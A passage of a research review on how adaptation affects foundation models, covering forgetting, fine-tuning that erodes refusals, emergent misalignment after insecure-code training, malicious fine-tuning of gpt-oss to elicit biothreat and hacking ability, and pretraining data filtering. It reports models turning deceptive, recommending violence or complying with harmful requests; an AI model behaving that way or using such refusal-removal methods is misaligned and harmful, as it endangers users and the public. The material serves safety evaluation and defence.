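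LoRA doesn't always protect a model from forgetting. In the version of ImageNet-RIB without the ImageNet step, the LAION-2B model's accuracy fell 52.5 points with LoRA, from 53.5% to about 1%, and 37.4 points with full fine-tuning. The LoRA result looks more like failed training than a general property of the method, but an adopter who trusted LoRA and skipped the test would have had a broken model. By contrast, *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) compared the two methods over 80 runs on satellite images and pets, and LoRA generally kept much more of CLIP's zero-shot ability at the same learning rate.

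The rule of thumb is unreliable partly because a small change to the weights can produce a large change in the features. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that full fine-tuning changed the weights only subtly but substantially reshaped the features in a network's deep layers, more than LoRA did. The number of trainable layers is no better a guide to how much the features change. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured how language models' internal representations changed in 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, and in 189 of them the change increased towards the output. In GPT-2, the final layer accounted for 99% of the change. Freezing the early layers of such a model would protect layers that would hardly have changed anyway. None of these measurements shows which changes harm robustness.

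### Longer pretraining and fragile weights

The amount of pretraining can also affect how much damage adaptation does. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter language model. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was no better than one trained on half as much text.

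To find out why, they pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer. At first, extra pretraining helped more than the growing sensitivity hurt, but when the changes to the weights were large enough, the harm eventually outweighed the benefit.

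Springer and colleagues explained the reversal with a two-layer linear model that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength *σ* lowers the pretraining loss by *σ²*. But it also gives noise another feature to damage, which adds *2dγ²σ* to the loss, where *d* is the number of inputs and *γ* is the size of the noise. After the noise, the model is better off with the feature only if

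*σ > 2dγ²*

With 100 inputs and noise of size 0.05, the threshold for feature strength is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09, but the noise then adds 0.15 to the loss. Longer pretraining adds ever weaker features, so it eventually makes the model worse with noise even though the model keeps improving without it.

Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate limits the damage but can also prevent the model from learning its new task. In the small models, choosing the best learning rate for the task avoided the problem in some cases but not others.

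These results concern the loss of general ability after fine-tuning, which isn't quite the same as robustness to a shift. The effect also didn't appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In the smaller model, it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. If the effect depends on that ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach it, but the experiments don't establish this.

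The sensitivity may grow because developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, rather than because of the number of tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), which gives this explanation, measured how much models' predictions changed after random noise was added to the weights. In the models it tested, sensitivity rose as the learning rate fell. If this explanation is right, a developer could make a base model easier to adapt by changing the learning rate schedule, without cutting the training short.

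Other experiments suggest that the effect varies between kinds of model. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in small vision models, meaning that a tiny disturbance early in fine-tuning had less influence on the final weights. In language models, longer pretraining could make fine-tuning less stable. But longer pretraining can also hurt adaptation in vision models. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) pretrained a network on handwritten letters, then used LoRA to adapt it to noisy letters rotated by 25 degrees. Copies saved late in pretraining were still good at reading clean letters, but they adapted more slowly and ended up less accurate on the altered ones.

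A developer could run the noise test before release, since it needs only the weights and some text. The test would show which of two saved copies is more fragile, though random noise only roughly approximates the changes a particular adopter will make.

### Whether attention explains the robustness

If robustness depends on what adaptation preserves, it would help to know which part of the model must be preserved. One candidate in a vision transformer is its attention, the weights that determine how much each image patch uses information from every other patch. Researchers often display these weights as maps and treat tidy maps as a sign of a good model.

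In August 2026, Ponnock ran a test that separated attention from features. He pretrained a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories. He then gave some new models all its weights and fully fine-tuned them. Others started from random weights and learned to copy only its attention maps, so they had to develop their own features.

The copying models reproduced the original attention almost perfectly. By a standard measure of difference between distributions, their attention was on average 97 times closer to the original than the fine-tuned models' attention was. Yet when training stopped, the copying models were less robust than the fine-tuned models, trailing them by 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 points in three pairs of runs on Ponnock's ratio of accuracy under shift to ordinary accuracy.

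Most of the gap arose because his stopping rule ended training when ordinary accuracy levelled off, while the ratio was still rising. When he let the copying models train for the full schedule, the gaps shrank to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points, although their attention had hardly changed.

He also forced the attention to change by penalising models whose patches all drew on the same parts of the image. The strongest penalty changed this overlap by half the difference between the copying and fine-tuned models, but had no detectable effect on robustness. With three runs per setting, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points.

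Ponnock concludes that the remaining shortfall probably comes from the features. His results suggest that an adopter shouldn't judge robustness from attention maps. They don't show that attention is irrelevant, because models trained from scratch without the copied attention reached a ratio of only about 0.42, compared with 0.49 for models that copied it, measured at the end of their schedules. The pretrained model had seen only ImageNet-100, so the fine-tuned models inherited no features from a wider range of images. A web-trained encoder might give them a larger advantage.

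Because of the timing result, an adopter who compares two methods in trial adaptations should either train both to the end of their schedules or compare them at equal ordinary accuracy. Otherwise the method that happened to stop later may look more robust.

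## How fine-tuning changes the safety behaviour of language models

Fine-tuning can also change how a language model responds to harmful requests, even when the training data have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a company's assistant used to refuse when people asked how to forge a prescription. The company fine-tunes it, and a tester might then find any of these problems:

- The assistant explains how to forge the prescription. It has become more compliant with harmful requests.
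- The assistant gives dangerous or hostile answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it follows training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code.
- The assistant replies "B", because its training data consisted of multiple-choice questions. It has lost competence, but an automatic judge may record the reply as harmful.

A single harmfulness score can mix all three, although each calls for a different remedy.

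Most experiments start from a model that has already had safety training. Some papers call this the "base" model, but a real base model has little refusal behaviour to lose. If a real base model answers a harmful request, that is poor evidence about how an assistant later made from it will behave. Testing the base model also can't show how durable the assistant's refusals will be. To measure that, the developer has to post-train a copy and then fine-tune it again. A tester can, however, directly measure what a base model knows, including dangerous knowledge.

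### More compliance after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5. After training on 100 harmful examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the top harm score rose from 1.8% to 91.8%.

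Ordinary instruction data also weakened both models' safety, though less. After one epoch (a single pass) through Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the top harm score. Mixing 250 safety examples into Alpaca lowered this to 21.8%, and mixing in 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. More epochs did not always do more damage, which Qi and colleagues attribute to overfitting also making a model worse at writing harmful answers.

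A more recent evaluation, carried out for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives a more mixed picture. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small assistants on five harmless datasets:

- Alpaca
- GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems
- Science10k, which contains science questions with worked reasoning
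- ARC, which contains multiple-choice science questions
- BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about a text

They tried four LoRA settings for each combination and trained for five epochs. After every epoch, they asked the model 1,840 harmful questions from four collections. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each answer was harmful, and a judge from the SORRY-Bench benchmark decided whether the model had complied or refused.

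Harm generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. By the fifth epoch, when accuracy on the task was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. A tester who stopped after one epoch would therefore have overestimated the harm in the version that a company would probably use. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful, for the version of each model that was most accurate on its task.

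| | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The rate fell in five of the sixteen combinations. Three of those involved the 4B Qwen model, which started with by far the highest rate. So harmless fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe, and a model with weak safety training may improve.

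Defences also give mixed results. SafeLoRA subtracts the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained model, treats the difference as the direction of safety training, and adjusts LoRA updates that depart too far from it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that its safest settings reduced harm in both Llama models on all four tasks in the table, but lowered the 8B Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another setting kept accuracy at 67.8% and still more than halved the harm. For the 8B Qwen model on Science10k, SafeLoRA increased harm and lowered accuracy. An adopter can use the method only if the developer has published the base model as well as the safety-trained one.

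Why would a model that learned to refuse start to comply after training on recipes and essay questions? It might no longer recognise harmful requests, or it might recognise them and answer anyway. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked for the answer in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They compared two sets of answers to the same harmful prompts:

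*compliance direction = average activation for harmful answers − average activation for refusals*

A second direction came from the difference between harmless and harmful prompts. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's activations on harmful prompts had moved far towards compliance but hardly at all towards harmless prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts also still formed separate clusters. The model had therefore kept the information that a request was harmful, but was more likely to comply with it. Most of this analysis used one model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, and separate clusters don't prove that the model uses the information when it answers. Still, an adopter shouldn't take a fine-tuned assistant's ability to label requests as harmful as a sign that it will refuse them.

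Adopters can use the same analysis to screen their data, by estimating how far each training example would push the model towards compliance and leaving out the worst. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to do the most damage, and toxic-content filters don't catch them.

### When the judge is wrong

The two highest figures in the table, 48.7% and 35.8%, are misleading. Both belong to Qwen models fine-tuned on ARC, where the correct response is always one letter. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues looked at how a version of the 4B model answered the safety questions, they found mostly single characters. Llama Guard had judged many of these to be unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. A company that relied on the score would have rejected this model as unsafe, and might have tried to fix it with more safety training, when the real problem was that the model could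 no longer hold a conversation.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers alongside their safety, since incoherent text usually has high perplexity. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format the fine-tuned model will receive in use. For example, a quiz model that answers only in letters could still pick the harmful option from a list.

Judges can disagree about coherent answers too. A model may respond to a harmful request with a safe explanation of the risks, which counts as compliance if the judge checks only for refusals. For the 1B Llama model trained on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate fell between the first and fifth epochs while the compliance rate rose. The results also depended on the choice of questions. After training on GSM8K, the 8B Llama model was safer than before on the SORRY-Bench questions but less safe on a set drawn from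 another benchmark, BeaverTails.

In *Lost in Refusal* (November 2026), Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham measured how much of a model's apparent loss of safety human readers would confirm. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese. They repeated the training with three seeds and tested the models on 291 harmful prompts in several languages. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, flagged 17.9% of the Korean answers, up from 5.2% before fine-tuning. The increase in English was only 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance. A company that tested only in English would probably have missed the increase in Korean.

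Poor Korean training data didn't explain the rise, because the rise was just as large when Nikkumbh and colleagues left Korean out of the training. The size of the change to the weights didn't explain it either. Fine-tuning had raised the Korean rate by 14.1 points, while random changes of the same size to the weights moved it by 0.3 points or less.

Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from before and after that training run, without knowing which were which. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, about 40% to 75% of the classifier's figure. One author also read the answers and found increases too small to rule out chance. After fine-tuning, the classifier also flagged more answers to harmless Korean prompts, by 5.5 points on average over the three seeds, probably in part because of the fine-tuned model's style. If all those extra flags were errors, and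 the same errors affected the harmful prompts, the average Korean rise would shrink from 12.7 points to 7.2.

The loss of safety was real but smaller than the classifier suggested. The study covers one model family in depth, and on a second family, Granite, only two of four readers detected a rise. An adopter can easily copy the method by running the judge on harmless prompts before and after fine-tuning, and having someone who speaks the language read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

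### Broad misconduct after narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On questions unrelated to programming, some of the models then recommended violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model supplied the insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

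Later experiments have reproduced the finding in other large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. But it tested the models on the eight open-ended questions from the original study, which Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. In the original study, 20% of answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

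Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used a larger test. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence, had each model complete every sentence three times, and scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and measured the gap:

*shift = score after secure code − score after insecure code*

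Comparing the two copies separates the effect of the bad code from whatever damage any fine-tuning on code would do. They did this twice for each of 12 open models, with different seeds. Only two models had a statistically significant shift both times, and three more had one in a single run:

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
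| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The shift was larger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 when GPT-4o was included. That correlation comes mainly from the few models above 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Whether an effect was classed as consistent could also depend on a small difference, since a shift of 1.02 counted and one of 0.99 did not.

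The last two rows are rare evidence about real base models. DeepSeek's base model shifted by 1.82 on average, about half as much as the safety-trained version. Across all the models, those that started with better alignment scores also had larger drops. This fits the idea that insecure code mostly erodes earlier safety training, though Schreiber and Goldstein note that the better-aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. A base model can still shift, so training on bad examples can be harmful even before safety training.

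Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misconduct to excess training. They saved copies of the model during each run and looked for the last one with no significant shift. In five of the seven affected runs, that copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task. A company could therefore save copies during training, test each for alignment, and keep an early one. OpenAI's service doesn't give access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the shift and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

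The advice to stop fine-tuning early is useful, but it doesn't solve the problem. "No significant shift" can mean that the test was too small to detect one. Under adversarial prompts, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so stopping early may have hidden the change instead of preventing it. When the training data were reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early never both prevented this and kept 90% of the task performance. Medical advice is much closer than code to questions about harm, so part of that result may be the models doing what they had learned, not misalignment spreading to new subjects.

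Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules, and none gave a clearly better-behaved model at the same or a lower loss. The results on code were more encouraging, perhaps because bad financial advice, like bad medical advice, is harmful in itself.

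They then asked whether the misconduct was already present in the pretrained model. For each test question, they compared how harmless the pretrained and misaligned models' answers were. On two sets of questions, with 320 and 1,414 items, the average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.30, so the pretrained model's score would explain about 9% of the variation between questions. The model's activations on a question before the narrow training predicted more of the variation in later scores, between 20% and 50%. A tester can therefore use the base model to get some idea of which questions will draw harmful answers. But the training data also matter a lot, and no one can predict from the base model alone how an unknown dataset will change it.

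### Harmful datasets with harmless twins

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues introduced EMERGE, a benchmark designed to separate misconduct from effects easily confused with it. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which had a harmless twin with the same prompts but good answers. Fine-tuning on the twins had an effect close to zero, which suggests that training on the same subject was not enough to cause misconduct and that the test questions did not provoke it.

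The benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. It leaves out items on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code gets no credit or blame for writing malware. It also tracks coherence, refusals and performance on ordinary tasks. For each behaviour, the score compares the rate before fine-tuning, *r*, with the rate afterwards, *r′*:

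*shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)*

The denominator is the room left for the behaviour to get worse. If a model was deceptive in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% after, the shift is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Dividing this way makes behaviours comparable but can make a modest change look large. Gemma-4-31B had a shift of 0.425 for deception. The models' starting rates for deception were between 46% and 70%, so its rate rose by between about 13 and 23 percentage points.

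Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the shifts were:

| Model | Average shift | Change in ordinary task performance, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

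Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size. This does not necessarily contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose earlier study found a consistent effect above 200 billion parameters, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had only 70 billion. The two studies agree about insecure code. EMERGE's models gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions after training on it. Most of the shifts in the table must therefore come from other datasets, such as bad advice and false facts, which can affect small models too. An adopter with a small model can be somewhat reassured by the results on code, but not by those on misconduct in general.

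Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost competence, because its ordinary performance fell by 6.7 points and its answers became less coherent. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much performance but shifted much less, so lost competence can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because LoRA adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between models mean little.

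A single misconduct score also does not show which behaviours went wrong. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. A bank and a children's publisher would presumably care about different behaviours, so both would need a separate score for each behaviour.

### Worst-case testing before an open release

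Adopters who want their model to stay safe need to consider whether fine-tuning will accidentally damage its safety behaviour. A developer who publishes a model's weights also has to consider people who want to remove that behaviour deliberately. Anyone can fine-tune public weights, and the developer can't recall every copy. A high refusal rate in the released model is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can use a fine-tuned version instead.

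A malicious fine-tuning test trains a copy of a model to be as dangerous as possible before the model is released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at OpenAI on gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained copies to stop refusing requests, to perform well with a web browser on biology tasks related to creating threats, and to solve capture-the-flag security exercises.

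OpenAI compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and of its own closed model, o3. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which covers models that could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, training made a large difference. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the trained copy scored above the approximate level of human experts. Testing only the released model would not have revealed this ability. Yet the trained copy beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by a single point, and fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above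 DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

In cybersecurity, training barely helped. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, all versions scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which training on security exercises didn't fix.

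Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI said in its August 2025 announcement of the study, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, that the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune the rival open models, so those models' true worst case is probably higher than their scores, which would make gpt-oss's added risk smaller than it looked. But requiring a new model to be no worse than those already available is a weak standard if every developer applies it. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them appearing to be the cause.

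### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so further training can bring it out again. A developer could instead try to stop the model from learning it. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half when pretraining gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect. On biology, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that was trained on the full data.

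O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more thoroughly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which came to 8.4% of the main training data. A less strict version sent some of these documents to a trained classifier, which kept those that were probably ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

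The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions on topics related to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no apparent loss.

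The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even under harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, whereas the filtered models' knowledge of biothreats stayed as low as before. The Wikipedia result may matter more to an adopter than the hostile test, because it means ordinary adaptation doesn't undo the protection.

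Filtering may have worked here, when halving the data did nothing for gpt-oss, because half of a large biology collection is still enough to learn from. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents were enough whatever the size of the training set. This is only a plausible guess, since the experiments also differ in almost everything else, including model size.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood hostile fine-tuning and supplied information together. Filtering also seems to work poorly against harmful tendencies. Models pretrained without toxic text weren't consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, which a filter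 can remove, while rudeness or a readiness to comply needs no special knowledge. If so, filtering offers little protection against the loss of refusals or the emergent misconduct described above.

The models were also weak by current standards, and the tests measured knowledge instead of the ability to carry out an attack. But missing knowledge is one of the few safeguards a developer can check directly in a base model, because, unlike refusal, it doesn't depend on later training.

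### How much a failed attack proves

As with attacks on image encoders, a failed attempt to make a language model dangerous shows only that the model resisted the methods tried, with the data and computing power the tester had. Someone who tested the best-defended models with fine-tuning alone, and then with supplied information alone, would have concluded that they were well protected and missed their weakness to O'Brien and colleagues' attack, which combined the two.

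The amount of effort matters just as much. A defence that fails after 300 steps passes any test that stops at 100, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They don't consider even their own 10,000 steps to be many. They think good data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, since the dataset they used and its test questions together cost more than $200,000 to make, but nobody has measured how much protection that expense provides.

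A result can depend on how many attempts an attacker is willing to make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional security challenges. That might deter someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed, but not someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer. They also list reasons they might have underestimated the model, including small training sets, simple tools, and the possibility that more pretraining could add back the missing biology text.

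A developer who reports that malicious fine-tuning failed should also report the methods, data and computing power used, and whether scores were still rising when training stopped. The result can become outdated while the weights remain public. Better tools and cheaper computing can make it easy later to carry out an attack that was too expensive at release.

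## Choosing the checks, and what the law requires

Malicious fine-tuning is one of many tests a developer could run before releasing a model. No developer can afford to run them all, and no finite set of tests would cover every use of a foundation model, whatever the budget.

Linear probing shows why an encoder that passes tests on stand-in tasks may still fail on a new one. Suppose the encoder's embeddings have 1,024 numbers, and the developer trains a linear classifier on them for each of 20 stand-in tasks with yes-or-no answers. At least 1,004 independent directions are perpendicular to the weights of all 20 classifiers, so a change to the input can move the embedding along any of these directions without changing any of their scores. A 21st task that depends on one of those directions could still fail badly. Adding tasks leaves fewer untested directions, but each test also covers only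 particular inputs and particular changes to them, and the developer can't test them all.

Even one product can need more tests than anyone will run, so somebody has to decide which conditions matter most. For example, a hospital testing a program that reads MRI scans might have to cover 4 makes of scanner, 5 contrast settings, 6 common image faults and 10 parts of the body. That makes 1,200 combinations. At 100 scans each, the hospital would need 120,000 labelled scans, before accounting for the patients' ages or diseases.

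### Writing a robustness specification

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose making that decision in advance and writing it down. They call each condition that needs testing a priority, and the list of priorities for a task its robustness specification. Setting a priority means asking what could degrade the input and which measure of performance has to hold up when it does.

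The usual adversarial test allows any change up to a certain size. For a model that reads health records, it might allow any edit of up to five characters. A test based on priorities would instead misspell drug names or swap one drug for another. The two kinds of test overlap, but each includes changes that the other leaves out. For example, a patient who moves during an MRI scan can blur the whole image. This is an ordinary problem, but it is a large change by most measures of distance, so a size limit could exclude it.

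Xian and colleagues also looked at how developers had tested more than 50 biomedical foundation models. The most common evidence of robustness was similar performance on several datasets:

| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 31.4% |
| Consistent performance on several datasets | 33.3% |
| Tests on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Tests on shifted data | 5.9% |
| Tests on synthetic data | 3.9% |

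These percentages fit a total of 51 models, so 5.9% would be three models. Consistent results on several datasets are weak evidence, because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. Five collections of scans from similar hospitals might provide little more evidence than one. Some developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but adopters can't use unpublished results.

### From a priority to a pass mark

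One of Xian and colleagues' two example specifications is for a chatbot that helps customers choose medicines sold without a prescription. Its priorities include conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, dosage limits, dangerous drug interactions, typing errors and requests for drugs that don't exist. The chatbot also has to refuse requests for prescription drugs. The specification lists scenarios without pass marks, so the numbers in this worked version are only illustrative:

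1. **Priority.** The chatbot must take account of drug interactions and the patient's history.
2. **What goes wrong with the input.** The customer mentions a medicine early in the conversation and misspells it.
3. **Measure.** The tester counts the conversations in which the chatbot recommends something dangerous in combination with that medicine, such as ibuprofen for a customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin.
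4. **Test.** Pharmacists write 300 such conversations, each in two versions, one with the medicine spelt correctly and one with it misspelt. They write another 300 in which the customer takes nothing that interacts.
5. **Pass mark.** The chatbot makes no dangerous recommendation in the 300 misspelt conversations, and gives a suitable recommendation in at least 95% of the harmless ones.

A chatbot that failed 1% of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of getting through 300 conversations without a failure. So a pass is fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, if the conversations resemble real ones. The harmless conversations catch a chatbot that refuses everybody, which would otherwise pass, like the encoder whose output never changes. The correctly spelt versions help diagnose failures. If the chatbot fails on those too, it probably hasn't learned about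 the interaction, and better handling of typing errors won't help.

Only some of this specification can be tested before adaptation. By putting a few worked examples in the prompt, a tester can check what a base model knows about drug interactions and whether misspellings disrupt its answers. Testing refusals, such as refusing to supply prescription drugs, requires a trial adaptation. The stock availability check depends on the pharmacy's own records, so it can't be run until the product exists.

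A developer with no particular product in mind could write specifications for several likely ones and start with the items they share. Xian and colleagues' two examples, selling painkillers and drafting reports on MRI scans, are very different tasks, but both specifications include long conversations, specialised vocabulary, paraphrases, typing errors and off-topic requests.

Xian and colleagues argue that, for efficiency, it is enough to protect performance against the problems people commonly expect. That seems reasonable for scanner faults but not for attacks, since an attacker will look for whatever a list of expected problems leaves out. Such a list won't include a backdoor's trigger or a shortcut that nobody has noticed. The article is also a proposal and reports no experiment showing that products tested this way fail less often.

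Test cases can be unrealistic as well. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that the datasets used in robustness tests don't always resemble routine clinical data in structure or completeness. Fixed tests can also become too easy. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* deals with this by changing exam questions that a model has already answered correctly and checking whether it still gets them right.

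### Which failures to look for first

A specification ranks conditions within one task. A developer also has to divide its effort between quite different failures, such as backdoors and shortcuts. Four questions can help. They are an original rule of thumb, not a published method:

- How many products would share the fault?
- Would it survive adaptation?
- Could an adopter detect it?
- Could anyone repair it later?

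A fault deserves attention before release if many products would share it, adaptation wouldn't remove it, adopters would probably miss it, and nobody could easily fix it afterwards.

| Failure | Shared by many products? | Survives adaptation? | Detectable by the adopter? | Repairable later? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor accuracy under natural changes | Often | Varies, and fine-tuning can cause it | Yes, with suitable data | Often |
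| Shortcuts | Often | Usually, if the encoder stays frozen | Only if someone suspects and labels the feature | Partly |
| Weakness to adversarial inputs | Yes | Often | Yes, with the weights | Partly, often at a cost in ordinary accuracy |
| Backdoors | Yes | Sometimes, and post-training can bring them out | Rarely, without the trigger | With difficulty |
| Loss of refusals | Less often, because each adaptation differs | Adaptation causes it | Yes, by testing before and after | Partly |
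| Dangerous knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a malicious adopter wants it | Not once the weights are public |

On these criteria, a developer should first check for poisoned data, and for dangerous knowledge if it plans to publish the weights of a capable model. It should then check for adversarial weakness and shortcuts. An adopter should first check for robustness to natural changes and for lost refusals, because only the adopter has the final data and weights.

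The ranking leaves out how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. For a pathology encoder that hospitals will use frozen, a strong dependence on the hospital's stain is probably more urgent than a hypothetical poisoning attack.

### What the EU requires of every model developer

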